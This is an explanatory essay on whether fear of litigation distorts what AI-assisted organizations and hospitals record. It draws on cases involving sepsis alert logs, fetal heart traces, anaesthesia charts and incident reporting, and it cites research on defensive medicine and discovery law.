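# Whether logging for liability distorts what AI-assisted organizations record

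## How records become evidence and why that may change them

Hospitals and companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) produce many kinds of records about it. Software logs model inputs and outputs, staff write notes and incident reports, meeting tools transcribe conversations, and engineers discuss faults in chat channels. Most of these records exist to keep the work going and to help people find out what went wrong. But the people who write them know that a lawyer for an injured patient or customer may demand them and read them to a jury. Researchers disagree about how much that knowledge changes what people record. A related question is whether the surviving records show why an AI system failed or are mainly used to assign blame.

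Distortion here means the difference between what an organization records when it expects a lawsuit and what it would record if it did not. Nobody can directly observe what it would have recorded, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### From the file to the courtroom

In a United States lawsuit, each side can compel the other to hand over relevant records during a stage called discovery. Few other countries have a process as broad. The federal text, *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, covers any nonprivileged matter that bears on a claim or defence and is proportional to the needs of the case, including material that would be inadmissible at trial. A companion rule, reproduced in Crushendo's *Rule 34*, lets a party request documents, sound recordings, images and stored data in the other side's possession, custody or control. An AI system's log and a transcript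 that a meeting tool made without anyone asking for it both fall well within that wording.

Most organizations delete records on a schedule, keeping each kind for a set retention period. Once a firm expects a lawsuit, it has to issue a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting relevant records. Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015), a federal judge can impose sanctions for lost electronic records only after finding that the party should have preserved the information in anticipation of litigation, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that further discovery cannot restore or replace the information. The harshest sanctions, such as telling jurors to assume that the lost record was unfavourable, also require a finding that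 the party meant to deprive its opponent of the record.

A firm that deleted a log on schedule, before anyone foresaw a claim, therefore usually faces no penalty in court. The risk is greater if a statute or regulation separately required the firm to keep the log. According to *Rule 37(e)*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, a court may then infer intent if the firm knew of the requirement and customarily followed it. The court may also decide that a lawsuit by someone the requirement protects was foreseeable all along.

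A party to a lawsuit can withhold some records from the other side. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. Work product, meaning material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit, is also largely exempt from discovery. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a study of how companies investigate hacking, explains that privilege can extend to a lawyer's outside consultants. Neither protection covers the underlying facts. A hospital can withhold its lawyer's memo about a failed alert, but not the log that the alert software already produced.

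### What a written warning costs

Negligence, the usual ground for such suits, means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. The plaintiff has to show what the defendant knew or should have known, and an email that names the risk supplies much of that proof. Punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, generally require something worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard of a danger. A juror can see such disregard in a memo showing that the defendant weighed the danger against the price of a repair and decided against the repair.

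In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to consider a car accident, varying whether and how the company had analysed the risk beforehand. Systematically weighing risk against cost made punitive awards more frequent, even when the company had followed the methods that government agencies use. Viscusi also describes a 1999 case in which a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over burns suffered in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. He attributes the award partly to the company's explicit analysis of fire risks and design costs.

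MacCoun was not surprised by this in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*. He pointed to the uproar over the Ford Pinto, which followed Ford's decision, after a cost-benefit analysis, not to make an eleven-dollar safety change to the car. Mock jurors who read a short scenario are not a real jury, and in later experiments Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, found that award levels varied with how the analysis came across at trial. But a company lawyer who thinks only some juries behave like this may still prefer that nobody write the analysis down.

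### Five possible distortions

An organization that wants to limit this exposure can avoid creating the record, soften its wording, or route it through lawyers. Woods and colleagues interviewed 69 people, including lawyers, insurers and the technicians who investigate breaches, and found that most of the lawyers discouraged formal reports or written lists of repairs. Some of the lawyers suggested edits that obscured the root cause. To route a record through lawyers, an organization might have outside counsel hire the investigators in the hope that privilege will cover their findings. The resulting report may be frank, but the engineers who could use it never get to read it.

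The fourth possibility is that organizations delete records early, which AI has made more tempting. In *The Documentation Paradox*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, bank lawyer Patrick Meson describes how one meeting with an AI notetaker yields a recording, a transcript, a summary, an action list and several drafts, where there used to be a single set of approved minutes. He advises companies to configure the tools to create fewer lasting records and to purge transcripts and prompt logs on a fixed cycle. A company must still keep what the law requires and stop the purge when a duty to preserve arises. Google was sanctioned over deleted chats after it failed to stop deleting them.

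Staff who want to look careful may instead record too much, adding warnings, acknowledgements and stock phrases that are of little use to later readers and make important details harder to find. Gross argues in *A Safe Harbor from Spoliation Sanctions* that the threat of sanctions also drives companies into costly over-preservation of electronic data. This is more a storage problem than an honesty problem, but investigators still have to search the excess for what is useful.

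### The case that liability improves records

The opposing hypothesis is that fear of exposure, or of lacking a record, makes organizations write more down and behave better. The law does give them reasons to do so. Company directors accused of failing to oversee a risk defend themselves with minutes and reports. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a safe harbour to companies that can show they followed a federal framework for managing AI risk. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article notes that this helps only companies that kept the paperwork.

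The best evidence that organizations can also learn from lawsuits comes from hospitals. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, Schwartz (2013) surveyed hospital risk managers, who handle claims and insurance, and interviewed 35 people responsible for risk or patient safety. Of the 413 survey respondents, fewer than 5% said their hospital rarely or never used litigation data to improve safety. About 86% often or sometimes searched new claims for lessons, and 81% did the same with material from discovery. Lawsuits revealed errors that staff had never reported internally. Of the 293 respondents who answered a question about apologies, 81% said their hospital had a policy of apologizing when it concluded that care had been unreasonable. Claims against the University of Michigan's health system, which discloses errors and offers compensation, fell from 136 in 1999 to 61 in 2006.

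Schwartz accepts that hospitals used to behave very differently. One risk manager recalled that the advice in 2000, when something went wrong, was to talk to no one and stay away from the patient. A decade later, patients could still sue, but according to the interviewees, accreditors and states had begun to demand disclosure, hospitals had found it cheaper than silence, and the law shielded many internal reviews from discovery.

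That legal shield also seems to have affected what hospitals recorded and discussed. In South Carolina the law protected peer reviews by doctors but not by nurses, and the risk manager of a small hospital there said that it held no nurse reviews, though they might have been useful. Another hospital had its staff complete the required incident report and put any further comments on a separate sheet that plaintiffs could not obtain. Two more limited their discussion of open lawsuits until they gained a federal status that protected those discussions. Some of the new openness inside hospitals therefore depended on keeping information from plaintiffs, which looks like distortion that a change in the law had relieved. Apologies to patients do not fit that reading. In states that shielded apologies, 84% of hospitals had an apology policy, compared with 80% in states that did not, a difference that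 was not statistically significant.

The survey's respondents may also be unrepresentative. About one in twelve of those invited replied, and hospitals with more than 400 beds made up 41% of the respondents but only 9% of registered hospitals. More important, risk managers know what their hospital does with its records but are unlikely to know what a nurse decided not to write down.

### A sepsis alert that fails

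Recording more does not necessarily improve understanding, because records serve different purposes. A diagnostic record lets an investigator reconstruct why a failure happened, while an attribution record shows who was responsible. A hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early, illustrates the difference.

Suppose a patient deteriorates overnight. The software displays an alert at ten past two, a nurse dismisses it, and doctors don't recognize the sepsis until nine. The hospital's log might contain any of the following.

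| Field | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| **Diagnostic** | |
| Model version and local tuning | Which model produced the score |
| Input data, including gaps | Whether the relevant test results had reached the model |
| Score and alert threshold | Whether the model rated the risk low or the hospital set the bar high |
| Time displayed, and any muting | Whether anyone had a chance to act sooner |
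| **Attribution** | |
| Who dismissed the alert | Whose decision it was |
| Reason chosen from the menu | How that person justified it |
| Sign-off | Who accepted responsibility for the patient's care |

The diagnostic fields matter because the same product works differently from one hospital to the next. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used American tool, across about 227,000 hospital encounters at four health systems. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system would have needed an alert threshold of 14, and the others 29, 35 and 37. A score of 30 would trigger an alert at only two of those four thresholds. Each system had also tuned the new model on its own past patients,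 and the old version kept calculating scores in the background, so a patient could have two scores at once. An investigator who has only the words "sepsis alert" and a time cannot tell which model produced the alert.

Missing data can mislead as well. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes a theoretical risk that an algorithm will rate a patient as low risk only because nobody has ordered enough tests, and that the reassured doctor will then delay ordering them. Muting alerts can also make them less reliable. Many hospitals silence an alert for some hours after it first appears, to spare the staff. When Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) simulated eight hours of silence in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where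 0.5 is no better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms suppressed later alerts when those would have been useful.

Compared with all this, the nurse's click explains very little. Tuttle and colleagues counted between 6 and 24 false alerts for every true one, depending on the method, so a nurse who dismissed every alert would be right at least six times in seven. Some alerts are badly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompted nurses about suicide risk because of an old entry in the patient's problem list, such as depression, whatever the reason for the admission.

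The reasons staff record are often uninformative too. In two Saudi hospitals, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, staff gave no reason for 37.7% of the medication alerts they overrode, and for another 43.3% they picked "physician approved override". Fewer than one override in 200 had a typed comment, and 68% of those comments were meaningless strings of letters. Typed comments can be useful, though. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes 98 comments on an American alert about blood pressure in kidney disease. In some, users disagreed with the recommendation, while in others they said that patients could not tolerate the drug or complained about disrupted work. A field for reasons can therefore help explain what went wrong, if staff have time to fill it in and feel safe doing so.

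AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions with other software, require more extensive records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask developers to keep the inputs and outputs of every component, the exact version and settings, timestamps, and a log of changes to the system. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends keeping the agent's whole trajectory up to the incident, with as much as possible of the text the model was processing along the way, to support both traceability and attribution. One log can serve both purposes, but problems arise when an organization keeps only the part that names a person.

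A person named in this way can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge of the water level and inferred it from a tank that stayed full, so they shut off pumps that were still helping. The press blamed human error. A record of the operators' actions alone would have supported that conclusion, and explaining why they acted as they did required evidence of what the control room had displayed. The nurse who dismissed the sepsis alert is in much the same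 position if the log holds a name and a click but no score, threshold or history of muting.

### To keep or to delete

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these pressures meet in one decision. A detailed log is worth 40 in learning, in whatever unit of money one likes. Much of that benefit goes to patients and to other organizations, and the firm itself captures only 10. The chance of a lawsuit is 2%. If one comes, the log is as likely to save the firm 1,000, by showing that it took care, as to cost it 3,000, by showing that it knew of the danger. The firm's expected return from keeping the log is

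10 + 0.02 × (0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 3,000) = 10 − 20 = −10.

Deleting the records yields the firm zero, so it deletes them. Most of what it would have lost in court would have gone to the injured person, so that part is largely a transfer, but the 40 that could have been gained by learning from the records is lost to everyone.

If a missing log adds 2,000 to the firm's loss in a suit, deletion yields 0.02 × −2,000 = −40. Keeping the log yields −10, so the firm keeps it. Any penalty above 500 would be enough if courts always imposed it, and the 2,000 penalty works as long as the chance that courts impose it is greater than one in four. European law creates the same kind of incentive through a presumption against firms that withhold evidence.

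If the firm expected its log to help in more than five suits out of eight, it would keep the log even with no penalty for deleting it. The firms most inclined to delete are therefore those that expect their logs to look bad, and those may be the most useful logs to learn from.

A penalty for missing logs makes a firm keep logs but doesn't make them candid. Suppose the firm can satisfy its duty with a thin log that records little beyond sign-offs and has no effect on a lawsuit. Suppose also that this log is worth 8 in learning, of which the firm captures 2. Since 2 is better than −10, the firm will keep the thin log and comply in full, but four-fifths of the learning will still be lost.

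### What would count as evidence

A sparse log or a short retention period does not prove distortion, because storage costs money and logs contain private information. Ezell and colleagues accept both as reasons for limits and cite the AI company Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Habit also explains a good deal, since many retention schedules date from the age of email and nobody has revised them.

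Better evidence would be a change in records that followed a change in liability, preferably compared with similar organizations elsewhere for which the law stayed the same. The two hospitals that spoke more freely about open lawsuits once federal law protected them are a small example, though a hospital that seeks such protection may have wanted to talk already. Testimony from interviews, internal emails or sworn statements can be direct evidence of motive, as the South Carolina risk manager's account is. But it is little help in estimating how common the practice is, and a witness who deleted records for fear of a lawsuit has a strong incentive to cite privacy instead.

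The remaining approach is to compare what people wrote with what a machine recorded at the same time. A nurse's note may differ from a monitor's log because the nurse was busy or misremembered, but such errors should sometimes make the nurse look better and sometimes worse. If the errors mostly favour the nurse, and do so more often after a patient is harmed, then being busy or misremembering are poor explanations for them.

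## Fetal heart traces, anaesthesia charts and defensive medicine

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they choose care or documentation more to avoid a lawsuit than to help the patient. The best evidence of this comes from the US military, where only some patients can sue. Under federal law, active-duty service members cannot sue for malpractice over care from military doctors on a base. Their spouses and children can sue over care in the same hospital, and so can anyone a civilian hospital treats under contract with the military.

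Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to estimate how doctors behave when they face no liability. According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, they examined the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013 and concentrated on hospital inpatients. They could not simply compare service members on and off base, because military and civilian hospitals differ in other ways. So they subtracted the difference between the two settings among patients who could sue in both:

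effect of immunity = (active duty on base − active duty off base) − (others on base − others off base)

Suppose, using invented figures, that spending averages 90 on base and 100 off base for service members, and 95 and 100 for everyone else. The differences are −10 and −5, and subtracting the second from the first leaves −5 as the effect of immunity. The method assumes that any other differences between military and civilian hospitals affect both groups equally. As a check, Frakes and Gruber looked at closures of base hospitals, which moved many service members to places where they could sue.

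Both methods produced similar results. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care, and their doctors ordered 22% less diagnostic testing. The researchers found no sign in death and readmission rates that these patients fared worse, but they did not consider this conclusive.

Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive. Military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary, so they may have less to gain from ordering a test. Service members are healthier than most patients. The estimate could also be too low, because a doctor on a base treats both kinds of patient and may carry cautious habits from one to the other.

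More important here, the study measures treatment, not documentation. It does suggest that liability adds to the file, since every extra test produces a result. But it provides no evidence about whether doctors who fear a lawsuit write longer notes, choose safer words or leave things out.

Other research on defensive medicine is less consistent. *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* reports that most studies have used state limits on malpractice suits as a stand-in for legal risk, with mixed results. A clinical review, also titled *Defensive Medicine*, notes that almost every survey of doctors finds the practice widespread, but cites an estimate that only 2.9% of inpatient costs are purely defensive. Doctors' reports of their own fear are therefore a poor guide to how much it changes what they do.

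### A test that is also a record

Continuous electronic fetal monitoring produces a record that is both a medical test and a potential court exhibit. During labour, an ultrasound sensor or an electrode detects the baby's heartbeat, and a machine plots the heart rate as a line alongside the mother's contractions. Staff look at the baseline rate, how much the rate varies around it, and temporary rises and falls. One kind of fall typically means that something has briefly squeezed the umbilical cord.

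Fetal heart monitoring is meant to find babies who are short of oxygen, which can injure the brain. A normal trace is good evidence that the baby has enough oxygen at that moment, but an abnormal one is much less informative. According to *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance*, most abnormal patterns are poor predictors of acidic blood, a sign of oxygen shortage.

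The alternative is intermittent auscultation, in which a nurse or midwife listens to the heartbeat at set intervals and writes down what they hear. This leaves a much thinner record, written entirely by the person whose care might later be questioned.

The continuous trace can be powerful evidence for a family. *As States Lose OB-GYNs, Some Look To Limit Medical Malpractice Risk* (Nayak, 2026) describes a birth near Salt Lake City in which staff kept raising the dose of a drug that strengthens contractions while the monitor recorded growing distress. According to court records, the mother did not have an emergency caesarean until nearly 12 hours after the first signs of distress. Her daughter was born with brain damage. In 2025 a judge found Steward Health Care, which had owned the hospital, liable for gross negligence and awarded the family $951 million. Without the trace, the family would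 have found it much harder to show when the distress began.

### What the trials found

For most births, continuous monitoring seems to do less good than its inventors hoped. In *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)*, Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical trials, reviewed 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. All but one compared continuous monitoring with intermittent listening. With continuous monitoring, newborns were half as likely to have a seizure, but caesareans were 63% more common. The review found no clear difference in cerebral palsy or deaths.

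Seizures occur in about one birth in 500. In *Continuous External Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring During Labor*, Dakkak, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) calculate from the review's results that staff would have to monitor 667 women continuously to prevent one seizure, and that this monitoring would lead to 15 additional caesareans.

The finding on deaths is uncertain because about one baby in 300 died, so even trials of this size recorded few deaths. The results are compatible with anything from a 41% reduction to a 23% increase. Most of the trials took place before 1994, and Cochrane rated only two as high quality. Supporters of monitoring can cite an analysis, reported in *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, that counted only deaths doctors attributed to lack of oxygen during labour. In that analysis, continuous monitoring reduced the odds of such a death by 58%, with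 a plausible range of 2% to 83%. A doctor can therefore reasonably use the monitor because it might save a baby, at least in a pregnancy with complications.

### How the outcome changes the reading

Experts often disagree about what a trace shows. *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals*, a research review, found marked disagreement between readers, and also when one person read the same trace twice. Readers agreed most on normal traces, which are the least likely to need a decision.

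Readers also change their minds once they know what happened to the baby. For *Does knowledge of fetal outcome influence the interpretation of intrapartum cardiotocography*, researchers at seven European university hospitals asked 123 doctors and midwives to classify 42 traces without telling them the outcome. Two months later, 93 of them read the same traces in a different order, this time with the pH of each baby's umbilical artery blood, which is lower when the blood is more acidic.

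| Blood pH at birth | Judgement | Outcome hidden | Outcome known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.05 or lower | Trace is normal | 8.8% | 2.1% |
| 7.05 or lower | Trace is pathological | 44.7% | 67.5% |
| 7.05 or lower | Deliver at once or quickly reverse the cause | 42.1% | 71.7% |
| 7.20 or higher | Trace is pathological | 23.4% | 14.1% |

Before readers knew the outcome, they were 1.9 times as likely to call a trace pathological when the baby's blood was very acidic as when its acidity was normal. That ratio rose to 4.8 once they knew the outcome. Knowing the outcome made the traces look far more informative than they had been for the staff who had to act on them.

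In planning a trial of software that reads traces, Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017, *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*) assumed that about 10 babies in 1,000 would have severe acidosis with a pH below 7.05. By a rough calculation, if staff judged ordinary labours as readers judged the 42 traces before learning the outcome, they would flag four or five of those 10 babies. They would also flag about 232 of the other 990, even if all 990 had normal blood, so fewer than one warning in 50 would be correct.

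An expert witness who reads a trace usually knows how the birth ended. The European researchers conclude that such witnesses must judge traces only on what staff could have known at the time. A court could arrange this by giving the expert the disputed trace among several others, without saying which baby came to harm. Similarly, in the New Zealand study *Clinician Identification of Birth Asphyxia Using Intrapartum Cardiotocography Among Neonates*, the clinicians who assessed the traces did not know the outcomes.

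The dispute in such a case is over whether a competent person would have seen danger in the trace. The machine's accuracy is not really in question, because the trace is a good diagnostic record of the heart rate. Hindsight makes the answer look more obvious, so a record that shows little about why staff hesitated can still support a confident finding of fault.

### Why hospitals keep using the monitor

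*When Evidence Fails to Change Practice* (De Vries, Kane Low and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 85% of women in labour in the United States have continuous fetal monitoring. Professional bodies have cautioned against its routine use in low-risk pregnancies. Obstetricians often explain this gap between advice and practice with the saying that the only caesarean that gets you sued is the one you don't perform.

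De Vries and colleagues tested that explanation by observing staff in a labour ward that handles about 4,500 births a year. Three of them spent 121 hours there, and the team recorded interviews with six staff. Fear of lawsuits came up, and one person called it the elephant in the room. But an obstetrician objected that colleagues mainly wanted to avoid harming the baby. Another remembered a mother whose baby had died after intermittent monitoring, and thought women could recover from an unwanted caesarean in a way this mother never would.

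The staff also disagreed about whether a trace would protect them. One obstetrician said that it wouldn't, because experts reinterpret traces once they know the outcome. A colleague agreed that almost anyone could make a good trace look bad, but said that most doctors still wanted more monitoring because they expected to be in trouble without it. Kripke (1999) had suggested in *Why Are We Using Electronic Fetal Monitoring?* that careful notes of intermittent listening might be easier to defend. There is little evidence for either belief about what works in court, but doctors can still act on them.

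Staffing explains the use of continuous monitoring at least as well as fear of lawsuits does. In the trials that found intermittent listening as safe as continuous monitoring, each woman had her own nurse, who listened every 15 to 30 minutes early in labour and every five minutes later. Kripke describes a university hospital that tried to make intermittent listening its main method without hiring more staff. Staff completed it for 31 of 862 patients, and the hospital gave up on it for most women. Fear of lawsuits cannot explain that result, since the hospital was already willing to do without the continuous trace.

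The trace also helps staff who don't know one another. In the ward that De Vries and colleagues observed, almost 40 doctors took turns covering low-risk patients and worked with about 200 nurses. An obstetrician said that relying on a nurse's note of a normal heartbeat required trust, which was hard to build among so many people. With a trace, the doctor could check the heartbeat personally. Nurses could watch several patients from a central screen and cover for one another during breaks. Many younger staff had never learned intermittent monitoring, the alternative, and one medical student did not know what it was after five weeks on the ward.

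The ward's electronic admission form used to order continuous monitoring by default. A committee of doctors, nurses and midwives changed the default to intermittent monitoring and required anyone ordering continuous monitoring to select a risk factor. Intermittent monitoring then became more common among suitable patients. The new form did not change malpractice law, so habit must have accounted for some of the earlier use of continuous monitoring. The hospital may be unusual, however. One of its obstetricians said that doctors at academic hospitals have more legal support than those in private practice and can take what feels like a greater risk.

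British practice suggests that medical reasons alone could account for much monitoring. According to *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, about 60% of women in labour in the United Kingdom meet the national criteria for monitoring. If American women are broadly similar, most of the US figure would remain even if every hospital followed those criteria. Lawsuits may have influenced the British criteria too, so the comparison does not completely isolate the medical reasons.

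Liability and habit are also hard to separate. In earlier research, De Vries and colleagues found that courts usually side with common practice when it conflicts with the best evidence, and that doctors who rely on a professional guideline in their defence often lose. A doctor who fears a lawsuit therefore has good reason to follow common practice, even when the evidence is against it. Fear of lawsuits probably slows any move away from the monitor, but staffing and training would keep it in wide use even without that fear.

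### Software that reads the trace

Software could read traces more consistently than people do, and without any information about how the baby fared. Brocklehurst and colleagues tested an early version of this idea between 2010 and 2013 with 47,062 women at 24 maternity units in Britain and Ireland. Every woman had continuous monitoring. For half of them, software also assessed the trace and showed a blue, yellow or red alert depending on severity, and staff decided what to do.

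The alerts did not improve the babies' outcomes. In the group with the software, 172 babies died or showed signs of serious illness soon after birth, compared with 171 in the group without it, or 0.7% of each group. In a sample of the children, development at age two did not differ significantly between the groups.

The trial's hypothesis was that much poor care results from failing to recognize an abnormal trace. A panel of experts reviewed the cases of 71 babies who had an adverse outcome and acidic blood, and judged that different care might have helped in 14 of the 35 with the software and 13 of the 36 without it. Better recognition evidently did not remove the problem. But the panel's judgements also deserve some caution, because it reviewed babies who had done badly.

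The software is much older than current AI models, so the trial provides little evidence about how well they would do. De Vries and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of trace reading by AI and other software, which also found no benefit for newborns. Part of the problem may be that heart rate is only loosely related to the baby's oxygen supply, in which case reading it more consistently would not help much. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *New Fetal Monitoring Tool Could Reduce Unnecessary C-Sections* (2026) describes a different approach, still in development, that uses ultrasound to monitor the baby's brain.

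This kind of software also creates new evidence. After the trial, Brocklehurst and colleagues ran the program on the recorded traces to find when alerts would have appeared for women whose staff had never seen any. An expert in a lawsuit could do the same with an old trace and show the court a red alert that nobody in the delivery room saw. A log of what the screen displayed at the time would show whether the alert had appeared.

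### Handwritten and automatic anaesthesia charts

Anaesthetists who kept charts by hand had more control over their records than obstetric staff, who cannot choose which heartbeats the monitor draws. The anaesthetists traditionally wrote down blood pressure and heart rate every five minutes, and could choose which reading to use for each interval.

In *Legal Implications of Automated Records*, a 2001 letter to the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, the Philadelphia anaesthetist Metz acknowledged that that choice reflected medical, ethical and legal considerations. Many operations produce at least one abnormal value, which often returns to normal without treatment. Metz argued that automated systems would remove this "editing function", and that the few charts that reached court would be far more likely to contain abnormal values that a hostile lawyer could ask about.

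This is close to an admission that records are distorted partly for legal reasons. But it is one doctor's opinion, and legal safety was only one of three considerations. There can be good medical reasons to leave out a reading, for instance when someone has leaned on the blood-pressure cuff.

Berry (2002) argued in a reply, *Advantages of Automated Anesthesia Record Prevail*, that automatic charts looked more professional, helped hospitals improve care and removed "subjectivity and potential dishonesty". Berry also asked whether Metz knew of any case in which an automatic record had incriminated an anaesthetist, since none seemed to have emerged despite years of warnings.

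Evidence from actual lawsuits mostly supports Berry. Researchers surveyed 55 anaesthesia departments that used automatic records, and the 24 that replied reported 41 malpractice cases since adopting them. Plaintiffs dropped or courts dismissed 30 of the cases, and no department said the record had hindered its defence. The survey cannot show whether handwritten charts would have done worse, and a department that had lost badly because of its record might not have replied. By 2011, fear of liability was no longer holding back sales as it once had. OR Manager's *Anesthesia systems catching on as liability concerns start to ease* (2011) reported that users now thought the systems reduced their risk.

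Automatic records can also hurt a defendant when they have gaps. In one case a patient suffered a serious complication during surgery, and the chart contained no vital signs for 93 minutes. The anaesthetist had been watching the monitors but had not noticed that they had stopped sending data to the chart. The gap was one reason the patient's side named the anaesthetist in a claim alleging inadequate monitoring. A log of the broken connection would have explained the gap, which otherwise looked as if nobody had been paying attention.

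### Fear or workload

Metz's account implies that handwritten charts smooth out extremes, with high values written too low and low values too high. Researchers test this by comparing handwritten values with a machine's readings for the same patient and checking whether the two differ more at the extremes. They need to compare each handwritten value with a typical machine reading from the surrounding minutes, because any single reading may be a blip.

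*Smoothing Effect in Vital Sign Recordings* looked for the effect on postoperative wards and found evidence against it. The researchers think it may still occur during anaesthesia, for a reason unrelated to lawsuits. A ward nurse can write down a measurement immediately, but an anaesthetist dealing with an emergency may have to fill in the chart from memory afterwards. The emergencies that create the most work are also the most likely to end in a lawsuit, so smoothed values in those charts would fit either explanation.

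Handwritten numbers in ordinary clinics can also err in one direction without much legal pressure. *Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program* reports that when 11 clinics replaced manual blood-pressure readings with automatic ones, the average recorded systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) rose by about 5 mm Hg. People who take readings by hand tend to prefer certain final digits, and the new machines may also have changed how staff took the measurement. Fear of a lawsuit seems an unlikely reason for a shift across so many routine visits, so an error in one direction is, on its own, weak evidence of defensive recording.

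Machines smooth data too. In *Artifacts annotations in anesthesia blood pressure data by man and machine*, a hospital's system received a blood-pressure reading every five seconds but stored only one value per minute, the median of the 12 readings. If the pressure jumps for 25 seconds, five of the 12 readings will be high, but the median will still come from the seven ordinary ones and the jump will not appear in the record. This rule applies equally to every patient, without anyone at the bedside choosing what to keep, and an investigator can allow for it if the hospital has documented it. An anaesthetist's selection is much harder to reconstruct, because the discarded readings and the reasons for discarding them are missing.

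### Looking for defensive charting

None of these studies measures whether doctors write longer notes when they fear a lawsuit, or whether they change notes after a patient comes to harm, so the evidence here for defensive charting is thin and depends heavily on statements like Metz's. Researchers could test both more directly with the electronic chart's audit trail, which logs who opened or changed each entry and when.

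Late entries alone would not prove a defensive motive. De Vries and colleagues saw that nurses who had no time to update a chart could scroll back through the fetal trace later and fill in the missing observations. The result was hard to distinguish from a chart kept up during the labour. An entry for three o'clock might correctly describe the trace at three, even though nobody had looked at it until five. That is a serious problem for an investigator who wants to know what the nurse knew at three, but the late entry may only mean that the ward was short of staff. Comparing late entries with the trace would help to distinguish defensive edits from entries that were merely late.

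Military hospitals would be a good place to test whether fear of liability distorts records, because the same staff treat patients who can sue and patients who cannot. Fear of liability would be hard to rule out if late or flattering entries were more common for patients who can sue. If they were equally common in both groups, workload or habit would be the better explanation.

Researchers could also use recent changes in state law to see whether charts change with liability. Nayak reports that New Mexico has capped punitive damages and raised the standard of proof, while Utah has added protection for doctors' personal assets. But a cap on damages might hardly matter to a nurse updating a chart at the end of a shift, even if it matters a great deal to the hospital's insurer.

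## Hospital incident reports and protection from lawsuits

An incident report is separate from the patient's chart. A nurse or doctor writes it to tell the hospital that something harmed a patient or could have. It usually contains a first-hand account of the event and, if known, the cause. The report goes to risk managers or patient safety staff, who decide whether to investigate. They may then retrain staff or change a policy, and the hospital must report some events to a state or federal agency.

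The Patient Safety Authority (2025), a Pennsylvania agency that collects incident reports from across the state, describes a case in which this worked well. One Sunday night a nurse noticed that her pager was not receiving alarms for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. She tested the other pagers on her unit, found that none of them worked, had a colleague watch the monitor and alerted the nursing supervisor. The fault affected the whole hospital, but nobody on the other units had noticed it. Engineers restored the alarms by 12:30 a.m.

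Nobody was likely to blame the nurse for a broken pager system. It is harder to report a colleague's mistake, or one's own.

### How much harm hospitals capture

The US Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) has twice measured how much patient harm hospitals record. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used patients' medical records to find harmful events, including those nobody had reported. The records came from a random sample of 780 people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. A first screening found possible signs of harm in 420 cases. Doctors then read those records and identified 302 harmful events, some of which were not preventable. HHS OIG asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured each event, and received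 answers about 293.

Staff had reported 40 of the 293 events, or an estimated 14%. They had reported only two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. Nurses wrote 31 of the 40 reports. Hospitals investigated 28 of the reported events and changed a policy after five. Information about a quarter of the events was not accessible to the staff who monitor safety and change policy.

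The follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, came out in July 2025 and traced events among 770 Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 events. They had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%. HHS OIG could not tell whether they had captured the remaining 16%.

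TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* treats this as an improvement on 2012, but the two studies measured different things. The 2012 study counted only events captured by incident reporting systems, while the later one also counted events found through other surveillance. Medical record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. Hospitals may well have become better at finding harm, but these figures do not show that nurses and doctors became more willing to report it.

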